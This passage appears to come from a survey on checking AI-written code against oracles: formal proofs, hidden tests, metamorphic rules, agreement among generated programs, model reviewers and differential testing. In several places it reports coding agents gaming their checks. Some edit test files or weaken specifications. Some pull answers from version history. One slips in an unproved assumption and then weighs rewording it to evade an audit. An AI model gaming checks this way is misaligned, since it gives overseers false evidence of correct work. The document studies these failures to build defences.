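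Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, address both the scarcity of successes and the temptation to cheat. Their reward gives partial credit for the conditions a program provably meets. For each category of condition $c$, such as postconditions or array bounds, the task fixes in advance the number $N_c$ that need proof. If the verifier reports $e_c$ failures, the program earns a weighted average of the proved shares:

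$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

Fixing $N_c$ in advance stops the model from raising its score by setting itself easier conditions. An audit then checks that the specification is unchanged and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. A complete proof that passes the audit earns a bonus of 2, and failing the audit brings a penalty.

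| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Accepted by the verifier after a change to the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it was supposed to prove | −2 or lower |

Partial credit can favour a wrong program over a correct one. Suppose the maximum function's two postconditions are the only conditions that count. A function that returns the first element provably meets one of them, because its result occurs in the array, so it scores 0.5. A correct function without a loop invariant scores 0, because Dafny can't prove either condition. Training therefore needs the large bonus to steer the model towards complete proofs.

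The reward still worked well. On held-out DafnyBench tasks that required both a program and a proof, a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% after training under the same settings with a plain pass-or-fail reward. On SWE-Proof, which pairs SWE-bench issues with formal models of the required behaviour, the success rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. On a set of Verus tasks, it rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although neither Verus nor Rust had appeared in training.

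Selection probably also made these scores somewhat too high, because Ma and colleagues evaluated the model every five training steps and reported the version with the best held-out score. This can't explain gains of 27 and 44 points, but it could explain part of a smaller gain they report. Help from a separately trained proof-writing model raised the DafnyBench result from 88.7% to 93.5%, a difference of six tasks out of 124.

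At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, the rate later fell to near zero. In one task, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model identified this and added an unproved assumption. The verifier accepted the result, but the audit penalised it. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

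The fall in audit failures shows that the model stopped using the tricks the audit can detect. It is weaker evidence about other tricks, because the same audit supplied the penalties. Comparing two specifications is reliable, but the search for unproved assumptions relies on a list of forbidden constructs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the list is only as good as its coverage of the language. The audit also does not help if the original specification is too weak, as in Tan's packing problem.

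In a further experiment, the agent had to write a patch to the real project along with the proof about the formal model. Before training, and with the proof-writing model's help, the agent completed the proof in 76.1% of held-out runs but passed the project's tests in only 59.6%. At least 16% of the runs therefore combined a valid proof with a failing patch. Training on both rewards raised the share of passing patches to 72.5%. On the training tasks the share rose more, from 52.7% to 82.4%, so some of the improvement didn't carry over to new issues.

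### Read-only, hidden and refreshed tests

Making the test files read-only is easy and reduces honest performance only a little. It works best against models that mainly edit tests, as Claude Opus 4.1 did in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. The grader should also run the tests from its own clean copy, in case the agent finds another way to change them. But a program can still recognise a test it can read and return the expected output.

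Hiding the tests reduced exploits to near zero in the same experiment. It also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because agents use tests to debug their work and to settle details that the description doesn't specify. A common compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide the rest for grading, as Smith and colleagues did with program repair.

The agent must also have no other way to get the answer. SWE-bench Pro keeps its grading tests hidden, but agents could get the reference solution from the version history. Ma and colleagues therefore ran each patch-writing attempt without network access, on a copy of the project with no later history. They graded each patch on a fresh copy and discarded any changes to test files or test settings.

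Hidden tests protect less against incorrect programs during training than during a single evaluation. Hiding tests prevents programs from being tailored to them, but it doesn't reveal errors on inputs that the whole suite omits. If no hidden test for the maximum function contains an all-negative array, a function that initializes its running maximum to 0 passes every time. Training will reinforce it even though the model has never seen the tests.

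Drawing new tests for each evaluation makes memorising old answers useless. If the tests are random samples of real use and were not used to train or select the final model, the $3/n$ bound on the failure rate also holds again when the program passes all $n$ of them. But new tests with the same gaps as the old ones miss the same bugs. Counterexample-guided synthesis is more powerful because it chooses each new test to make the current program fail, but it needs a specification and a verifier that can search for such tests.

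Counterexamples can also be used to repair the oracle. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier project in which one agent looked for exploits, another changed the grader to reject them, and a third checked that honest solutions still passed. On KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-processor code, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 62% to zero. Each exploit acts as a counterexample to the grader, but this process does not prove that no exploits remain.

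In their own repairs, Luo and colleagues found that blocking a recorded exploit wasn't enough, because the same protected information could remain available by another route. They therefore had agents attempt each repaired task afresh and examined the new passes by the original standard. None of the new attempts against the final repairs reached the protected information, and every pass was legitimate, but the evidence covers only three case studies and the agents available at the time.

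## Checks for code that has no strong oracle

Much software has no formal specification and no older program that does the same job, and working out the expected outputs by hand takes too long. Developers then use weaker checks.

| Check | What it examines | Verdict | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based or metamorphic test | Outputs on many generated inputs | Whether a general rule held every time | Errors that obey the rule, or that need an unusual input |
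| Agreement | Outputs of several programs written for the same task | Whether they match | A mistake that the programs share |
| Review by a language model | Source code and a description of the task | Approval, a score or a list of suspected bugs | Violations of rules that the model didn't infer |
| Review by a person | The same, plus knowledge of how people use the program | Approval or objections | Whatever there is no time to read |

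### Testing relations between outputs

In property-based testing, a developer describes the permitted inputs and states a rule that the program should obey, and a testing framework searches for an input that breaks the rule (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, 2025). The rule can be a full specification or something much weaker. Metamorphic testing uses rules that relate the outputs of different runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output for any of them. For example, reordering an array must not change its maximum, so if a function meant to find the maximum returns 3 for [3, 1, 2] and 1 for [1, 2, 3], at least one of those results is wrong.

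Here are three such rules for the maximum function:

- Reordering the array leaves the result unchanged.
- Adding 5 to every element raises the result by 5.
- Joining two arrays gives the larger of their two results.

The table shows which rules reject each of four faulty programs, given suitable arrays.

| Faulty program | Reordering | Adding 5 | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first element | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
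| Start the running maximum from 0 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Return the smallest element | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Return the maximum plus 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The last program is always wrong, yet it obeys all three rules. A fourth rule, that a one-element array returns its element, would catch it. Together with the joining rule, this one leaves room for only one function $f$, because any array is a series of one-element arrays joined together:

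$$f([x_1, \dots, x_n]) = \max(f([x_1]), \dots, f([x_n])) = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Two simple rules therefore completely specify the maximum. Few programs have such a small and complete set of rules, and a developer who has collected a dozen plausible ones usually can't tell which errors all of them would miss.

Even a good rule exposes a bug only if the test includes the right input. For example, the function that starts from 0 breaks the rule about adding 5 only when the array is all negative. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark PBT-Bench around this difficulty. They planted 365 bugs in 100 problems based on 40 Python libraries, designed so that a framework's default random inputs almost never trigger them. An agent has to find the rule in the documentation and then steer the generator towards inputs on which the code breaks it.

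A search for bugs can also use the rule as a guide. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, in which a language model writes down the rules a program appears to follow, and a fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to violating them. On two benchmarks of security bugs, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading agent-based systems.

A violation shows that either the program or the rule is wrong. For instance, the rule that reordering a list of numbers doesn't change its sum often fails for floating-point numbers, because rounding slightly changes the result. Such false alarms are a bigger problem when an agent infers the rules. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that reads a Python module and its documentation, proposes rules and tests them. Anthropic reports that the agent found hundreds of potential bugs in popular libraries such as NumPy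 and Pandas. Researchers then examined each one by hand before telling the maintainers, a more laborious process than Anthropic would use for its own code reviews.

### Agreement among generated programs

A language model can easily write many versions of the same program, so a developer can compare them. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a model write both the candidate programs and the tests, including each test's expected output. Some of these tests are wrong. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and returns a program from the group with the highest score.

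Suppose a model writes six maximum functions and four tests, the last of which has the wrong expected output:

| Group | [1, 2] → 2 | [3, 1] → 3 | [−1] → −1 | [2, 5] → 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct functions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Two that return the first element | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| One that starts from 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 × 2 = 2 |

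CodeT returns a correct function, even though the functions that return the first element pass just as many tests. But if the model had written five functions that start from 0 and only one correct function, the faulty functions would score 10 and the correct one 3, so CodeT would return one of the faulty ones.

CodeT assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent samples and that wrong programs rarely behave alike. With an OpenAI model of the time, it raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved by a single chosen program from 47.0% to 65.8%. At least one of 100 candidates was correct for 92.1% of the tasks, so CodeT still often chose a wrong program when a correct one was available. On hard contest problems, the share solved rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard bad tests, but doesn't treat the result as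 a guarantee.

CodeT picks a program but doesn't estimate how likely the choice is to be wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, supply part of that estimate. They define a model's incoherence $I$ on a task as the probability that two programs it writes give different outputs on a random input. Its error $E$ is the probability that one of its programs gives a wrong output. When two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. Each is wrong with probability $E$, so the probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed $2E$, and therefore

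$$I \le 2E$$

If a model's programs disagree on 10% of inputs, at least 5% of their outputs must be wrong. But programs that always agree may still all be wrong.

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 language models on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 426 basic Python tasks. They had each model write ten programs per task and ran the programs on about a thousand generated inputs. The programs disagreed with one another on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where any of a model's programs made an error. A disagreement doesn't show which of the ten programs is wrong.

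There were no false alarms. The inequality guarantees this when each input has exactly one correct output. Returning the elements that two lists share, in any order, does not meet that condition, because two correct programs could return the same elements in different orders.

Agreement was weaker evidence. An average of 30% of outputs were wrong across all MBPP tasks, and 19% were still wrong on tasks where the ten programs never disagreed. On HumanEval, the average fell from 11% to 5%. Writing more programs helps, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%.

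### When separate programs share a mistake

Engineers relied on agreement between programs long before language models. Some proposed testing safety-critical software by running two separately written versions and accepting the output whenever the two matched. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested this idea.

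Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

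Given each program's own failure rate, two or more would fail on the same input about 126 times in a million if the failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

The programmers made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities contained these mistakes, so a shared course can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people make mistakes in the same parts.

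Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one application and didn't mean that multiple versions were useless. Proponents of the approach attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson rejected some of the criticisms as inaccurate.

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, so the question is practical again. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed, but two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

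Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents.

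Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. They call this strong evidence that voting is useful. Voting clearly protects against one unusually bad program, but it does much less against the common mistake. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing that mistake. If so, about 31% of groups would include at least two of the 18, which would outvote a correct third program. In the experiment, 32% of the groups failed on at least one input. On the same assumption, about 5% of groups would consist entirely of programs with the mistake, and comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

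The evidence from a wider range of tasks is similar. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs by 12 models for 224 contest problems and discarded any that failed three basic tests. On the average problem, 65.9% of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would by chance. For edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the share was 71.8%. Part of this excess arises because some tests are harder than others for every model, but shared failures make the programs less useful for exposing one another's errors whatever the cause.

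A vote among five programs from several models raised the share of problems handled correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved only 24% of that improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. CodeT and the incoherence measure both compare programs from a single model, so a developer who uses either would probably catch more errors by using several models. Most of the 12 models were small or, by late 2026, old. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

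Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can establish how independent separately written versions of a program are when the software must almost never fail. The argument applies equally to generated versions.

### Language models as reviewers

Developers can also ask a language model whether a program looks right. They often give it a rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one, such as "handles an array with one element" or "uses clear names". This works for qualities that no test measures, like readability. A rubric makes the judgement more orderly, but if it doesn't mention negative numbers, a maximum function that starts from 0 can still receive full marks, even though it returns 0 when every number is negative.

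Reviewers of this kind make many errors when checked against known answers. GPT-5.3 Codex, for instance, approved about a quarter of its own faulty specifications, and the models that read coding agents' transcripts missed roughly half of the exploits on large projects.

Asking the reviewer for an input on which the program fails makes its objections much easier to trust, because anyone can run the program on that input to check them. Vaughan (2026) summarises a study by Xie and colleagues, who had coding agents audit 20,375 programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. Five agents together found real bugs in at least 906 programs, or 4.4%. An agent running GPT-5.4 found 589 of these alone, so it missed at least 35% of the faulty programs. One agent's failure to find a bug is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct.

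Without a failing input, false alarms are the main difficulty, and their rate varies widely. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the rate for the rest may be lower. *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* (etn.se) reports that the same model produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and that the maintainers rejected four. Other AI tools had already helped remove a few hundred bugs from curl, so fewer real ones were left to find. This low base rate raises the share of false positives, as a low base rate of correct programs does in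 synthesis.

False alarms do more damage when another agent acts on them automatically. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) examined patches that had passed all their tests before models reviewed and repaired them. Imbue, which develops coding tools, advises giving the repairing agent softer instructions that let it leave difficult objections to a person.

### Telling the reviewer which rule to check

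Anthropic's December 2026 study, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, shows how much a reviewer's success depends on knowing what the code should do. The study involved logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule, or invariant, without necessarily crashing. These invariants often aren't written down.

The researchers took 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression program zstd and one from another compressor, Brotli. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before the repair and tried four methods:

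- In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests its suspicions.
- In an informal correctness proof, it argues in writing that the code is right, without a proof checker.
- In assisted fuzzing, it helps a fuzzer to search for failures.
- In symbolic execution, an engine runs the program with symbols in place of actual values and works out which values would lead to a fault.

The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and received no score until the run ended. A bug counted as found if an input produced different results in the buggy and repaired programs, so the repaired program served as a reference implementation. Each method had three runs per bug and needed to succeed in only one.

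In the blind trials, the model had to infer the violated rule from the code. In the informed trials, the researchers supplied it.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two best methods found almost every bug when given the rule, but missed about half or more without it. The model could therefore check a stated rule very well, but mainly struggled to work out which rule to check. Fuzzing found no bugs in the blind trials, so lucky inputs are unlikely to account for many of the other successes.

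The informed results probably overstate what a written list of rules would achieve in practice. The researchers supplied the rule that the code violated, which reveals both that a bug exists and roughly what kind. For example, a reviewer of the maximum function who is told only that the result must occur in the array would suspect the line that sets the running maximum to 0. On a real project, the same rule might be one of several hundred, nearly all of which the code obeys. The benchmark also didn't penalise wrong guesses, so it measures how many bugs a method finds but not how many false alarms it raises.

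The researchers repeated the blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of this improvement. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Nine bugs went unrecognised by every model. Of those nine, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, or 56%, compared with 83% of the other bugs. The improvement on the unrecognised bugs suggests that memory doesn't explain all of the gains, but the size of its effect is uncertain because there are so few bugs and well-known ones may be easier to spot.

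Bugs that nobody had reported are better evidence on this point, since a model can't have memorized them. The benchmark runs exposed 316 other bugs in the same projects, although a language model verified them. Maintainers already knew of 189, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. In separate work, code review found a flaw in macOS that let a local user gain full control of a computer. Informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the Linux component that checks whether small programs can safely run inside the kernel, and several dozen in the Rust compiler's type checks. One of the Rust bugs let the compiler accept a program that read memory after releasing it, an error Rust should rule out. Both the Linux component and the compiler are oracles, so these bugs are false acceptances in tools that other software relies on.

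### Whether people can keep up

Human reviewers know things about a program's use that its source code doesn't show. Mythos Preview rated one flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. The maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. Help Net Security compared the model's severity ratings with independent ones for 27 published vulnerabilities and found that the model had rated 13 too high and one too low. Only one of the eight it rated "critical" was also critical in the independent ratings, so a team that worked through the reports in the model's order would have started with the wrong ones.

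People also notice when a change works but doesn't suit the project, as the maintainers who rejected passing SWE-bench patches did. But they are inconsistent and, above all, slow. By 22 May 2026, outside reviewers had examined only 8% of the 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97. Many repairs were still in progress, but The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious bug took two weeks to fix on average. In a July 2026 survey of more than 80 security leaders by Echo, a software security company, 37% said the biggest barrier to a more secure supply chain was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned to invest next in finding more.

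Those figures concern reports about existing code, but new code presents the same difficulty. The agents that translated Bun added about a million lines in 11 days. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one careful reviewer would need more than 3,300 hours to read them all, or over a year and a half of full-time work, and the code would have changed many times by then.

Reviewers therefore have to choose what to read. A failing input helps them choose because they can confirm in seconds that the program behaves as the report claims, though they still have to decide whether that behaviour is wrong. The December experiment suggests that the time saved is well spent writing down the rules the code should obey. A person who knows the project can often state in one sentence a rule that a model would have to guess from thousands of lines of code. The developers can then check every later version against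 that rule with generated tests and model reviewers.

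## Combining proofs, reference programs and tests in one system

Developers can usually combine tests, reference programs and proofs so that each makes up for a weakness in another. Tests can discard most bad candidates before developers try to prove the rest correct, or a slow program that has been proved correct can serve as the reference for a fast one that hasn't. More recently, researchers have turned existing tests into specifications and proved that programs meet them for all inputs up to a size limit.

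### Tests to search, a proof to decide

STOKE, which Schkufza and colleagues presented in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), is a superoptimizer, a program that searches for the fastest machine code for a given task. The user supplies a program compiled without optimisation, called the target, which is the reference implementation. STOKE optimises only loop-free code, so if the target contains loops, it picks out stretches of instructions without them.

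In the maximum function, one such stretch is the step inside the loop that keeps the larger of `best` and the next element $x$. A compiler's unoptimised version might take ten instructions, but three are enough: copy `best` into the result, compare `best` with $x$, and copy $x$ into the result if `best` was smaller. STOKE has no rule for deriving the short version. It makes random changes, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them, and gives each new program $R$ a cost relative to the target $T$:

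$$\mathrm{cost}(R, T) = w_e\,\mathrm{eq}(R, T) + w_p\,\mathrm{perf}(R)$$

STOKE scores each candidate program with two terms. The first measures how far the program's outputs are from the target's, and the second estimates its running time. During the search, STOKE computes the first term from tests. It generates random inputs from the user's annotations, runs the target on them and records the results. The term counts the wrong bits in the candidate's outputs, so an output with few wrong bits gets a smaller penalty than one with many. If the right result is 5 (101 in binary), a program that returns 4 (100) has one wrong bit.

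STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the cost, and keeps one that raises it by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 0.1$, it keeps about 37% of the changes that add 10 to the cost. It needs to keep some changes that raise the cost because replacing several instructions with one usually takes a series of changes, and the program may be wrong until the last change is made.

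One group of STOKE's threads searches for programs that behave like the target. Another then tries to speed up these programs and the target. STOKE takes the results whose cost is within 20% of the lowest, times them on a real processor and returns the fastest.

Passing the tests isn't enough for a release, however. Suppose a random change replaces the signed comparison with an unsigned one, which has no negative numbers. A 64-bit −1 has the same bits as $2^{64} - 1$, so the new program treats it as enormous:

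| `best` | $x$ | Right result | Result with the unsigned comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| −1 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

If the user's annotations produce only non-negative numbers, this program passes every test. A symbolic validator treats both inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to look for values on which the two programs differ. Here it would find a pair such as (−1, 4), which can be added to the tests before the search resumes, as in counterexample-guided synthesis. If no such pair exists, the programs agree on all $2^{128}$ possible pairs. This check is translation validation, applied to code from a random search instead of a compiler. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) acknowledges that without it, the tests only partially define correctness.

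Running the tests first makes proof practical, because the system then tries to prove only the candidates that pass. Suppose a search produces a million candidates and each proof attempt takes a second. Trying to prove them all would take more than 11 days. If testing each candidate takes ten microseconds and one in 10,000 passes, the tests take 10 seconds and the remaining 100 proof attempts take another 100 seconds.

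The tests can't weaken the final guarantee, because every accepted program still has a proof. A test with a wrong expected output could make STOKE discard a correct program, but the only harm would be a missed improvement. Requiring a proof also limits the harm from training the generator. *Learning to superoptimize programs* trains the part of STOKE that proposes changes, so that the search reaches a lower value of the cost function within a fixed number of steps. If the cost function's correctness term relies on tests alone, this training can favour incorrect programs that pass the tests, but a validator at the end would reject them.

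The proof shows only that the new code behaves like the target, including any bugs, and it holds only if the description of the processor's instructions is accurate. It also doesn't cover speed, which STOKE measures on particular inputs.

### A proved model beside a fast program

A proof of equivalence is practical for a dozen instructions but much harder for a large production program. Amazon's developers instead wrote a simple Lean model of Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application, and proved theorems about the model. They then used differential testing to compare the model with the production Rust code.

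A Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests that meet its conditions. For example, a photo-sharing service might permit staff to view photos and forbid anything by a suspended account. The authorizer, the part of Cedar that decides each request, combines them like this:

| A permit policy applies | A forbid policy applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Deny |
| No | Yes | Deny |
| Yes | No | Allow |
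| Yes | Yes | Deny |

*Cedar* (2024) lists the properties that the developers proved:

- If any forbid policy applies, the authorizer denies the request.
- If no permit policy applies, it denies the request.
- If it allows a request, some permit policy applied.
- Slicing is sound. An application with many policies may evaluate only a selection (a slice) for each request, and no policy outside the slice could have applied.
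- Validation is sound. If Cedar's validator accepts a policy, evaluating it on data of the declared types always produces a value and never gets stuck on, say, a comparison of a number with a piece of text.

The second and third properties are the same statement in two forms. More importantly, an authorizer that denied every request would satisfy the whole list, because the properties protect against unauthorised access but never require the authorizer to allow anything. Comparing the Rust authorizer with the model can catch this fault. The model allows the request in the third row of the table, so the two would disagree as soon as a test included such a request.

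*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the developers didn't release the Lean program itself because few programmers know Lean and it lacks many useful libraries. Lean also compiles to C, which doesn't prevent memory errors, so a compiler bug could become a security hole. Fuzzing lean-zip exposed a similar danger, an overflow in Lean's runtime.

The guarantee for the Rust code combines a proof with a statistical estimate. Let $M$ be the model, $R$ the Rust program and $\varphi$ a property that the model satisfies on every input. Wherever the two programs agree, the Rust program satisfies $\varphi$ too, so

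$$\{x : R \text{ violates } \varphi \text{ on } x\} \subseteq \{x : R(x) \ne M(x)\}$$

If $n$ independent random comparisons reveal no difference between the Rust program and the model, the $3/n$ rule bounds how often they differ on generated inputs, and therefore also how often the Rust program violates the property. After 100 million comparisons, the Rust program violates the property on fewer than 3 in 100 million generated inputs, with 95% confidence. The same comparisons cover all the model's properties, including any that the developers prove later.

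The bound applies only to the inputs that the generator produces. If a generator chose a user and a photo at random from a thousand of each, and independently wrote a policy about one user and one photo, the policy would apply to about one request in a million. Both programs would agree on nearly every request only because no policy applied and both denied it. A useful generator therefore builds requests to fit the policies. Even then, a low failure rate gives limited assurance for security software, because an attacker looks for the rare input that fails.

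While writing the model and proving the validator sound, the developers found and fixed four bugs. By 2024, differential and property-based testing had exposed 21 more in various components. These counts don't measure the methods' relative effectiveness, because each can catch bugs the other misses. The four bugs were errors in the validator's design, and if the Rust code had followed the same design, it would have agreed with the model and differential testing would have missed them. The proofs couldn't detect mistakes in the Rust code. *Cedar* also reports that just writing a formal specification exposed other subtle bugs, because it made the developers think through unusual cases.

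A newer project, FlashProve, has the same structure. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply, so customers can check which model answered them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it has a fast verifier in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean as a reference. A theorem shows that the Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the system's soundness theorem, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Forged proofs are the most informative tests for such a pair, because a C++ verifier that accepted everything would still agree with the Lean verifier on every valid proof.

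FlashProve's developers don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match. Someone has to check by reading the Lean statements, and the developers provide an interactive tool to help.

A formal model can also be written after the program it describes. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython, its main implementation, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. For instance, C's unsigned numbers wrap around past $2^{64}$ and Lean's integers don't, so the copy of a function that computes the length of a range uses specially defined arithmetic that wraps. The agents compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work.

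By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed this review, and the project covered about 16% of CPython. It had also produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The agents found these bugs when they tried to prove that the copies behaved sensibly in every case. Comparing the copies with the originals couldn't have exposed them, because a faithful copy has the same bugs as the original.

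### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Most software has neither a model nor a formal specification, but many widely used libraries have fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them for open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a small function that receives bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to the library. A run that reports no error shows only that one input was harmless.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, described how they had turned such tests into specifications in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Let $\mathrm{safe}(x)$ mean that the program, given input $x$, exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The fuzzer checks $\mathrm{safe}(x)$ for the inputs it tries. The specification is

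$$\forall x.\ |x| < 64\text{ MB} \Rightarrow \mathrm{safe}(x)$$

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude proved the statement for 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

The same property applied to every library, so nobody had to work out what each one was for. That property is also easier to prove than correctness. A fuzz test for the maximum function might split its input into 64-bit integers and pass them to the function as an array of length $n$. To prove that the function never reads outside the array, the loop invariant needs only $1 \le i \le n$ and nothing about `best`. An input of fewer than eight bytes gives an empty array, so the proof would fail until the test or the function handled that case. It would also fail if the loop ran one step too far. But the function that starts from 0 would pass, as would one that always returned the largest machine integer.

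The researchers compiled each program for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Claude wrote proofs about the resulting machine code, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. That is more than ten times the length of the Riemann proof. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

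Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026) gives several examples:

- A counter in decompression code could drop below its minimum and cause a write outside the permitted memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, when it also used more than 2 GB of memory.
- A program could read outside its permitted memory after a particular sequence of file operations.
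- The widely used XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability, which OpenNET identifies as CVE-2026-56132.

More fuzzing may not find a bug like the one in the image decoder. Fuzzers favour short inputs because these take less time to run, and a fuzzer that never tries an input of the size that triggers the bug will miss it however long it runs. A proof attempt treats the input length as an unknown, so it has to account for that size too.

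When Claude repaired a program, it wrote a new proof for the repaired version. That proof doesn't cover copies already in use, or later releases if the maintainers choose a different repair. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for those that Claude couldn't prove and the parts of the system that users have to trust. It has invited others to check them.

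### What the no-crash theorems assume

Proving properties of machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base, because a compiler bug would show up in the code under proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason to verify machine code and adds that one method can then handle programs from many languages and compilers. He also notes that RISC-V is easier to model than x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers, but much less common in practice. Someone who runs an x86 version of one of the 123 libraries has a different file from the one in the proof. The theorem carries over only if both compilations preserved the meaning of the source code, so that user has to trust the compiler again.

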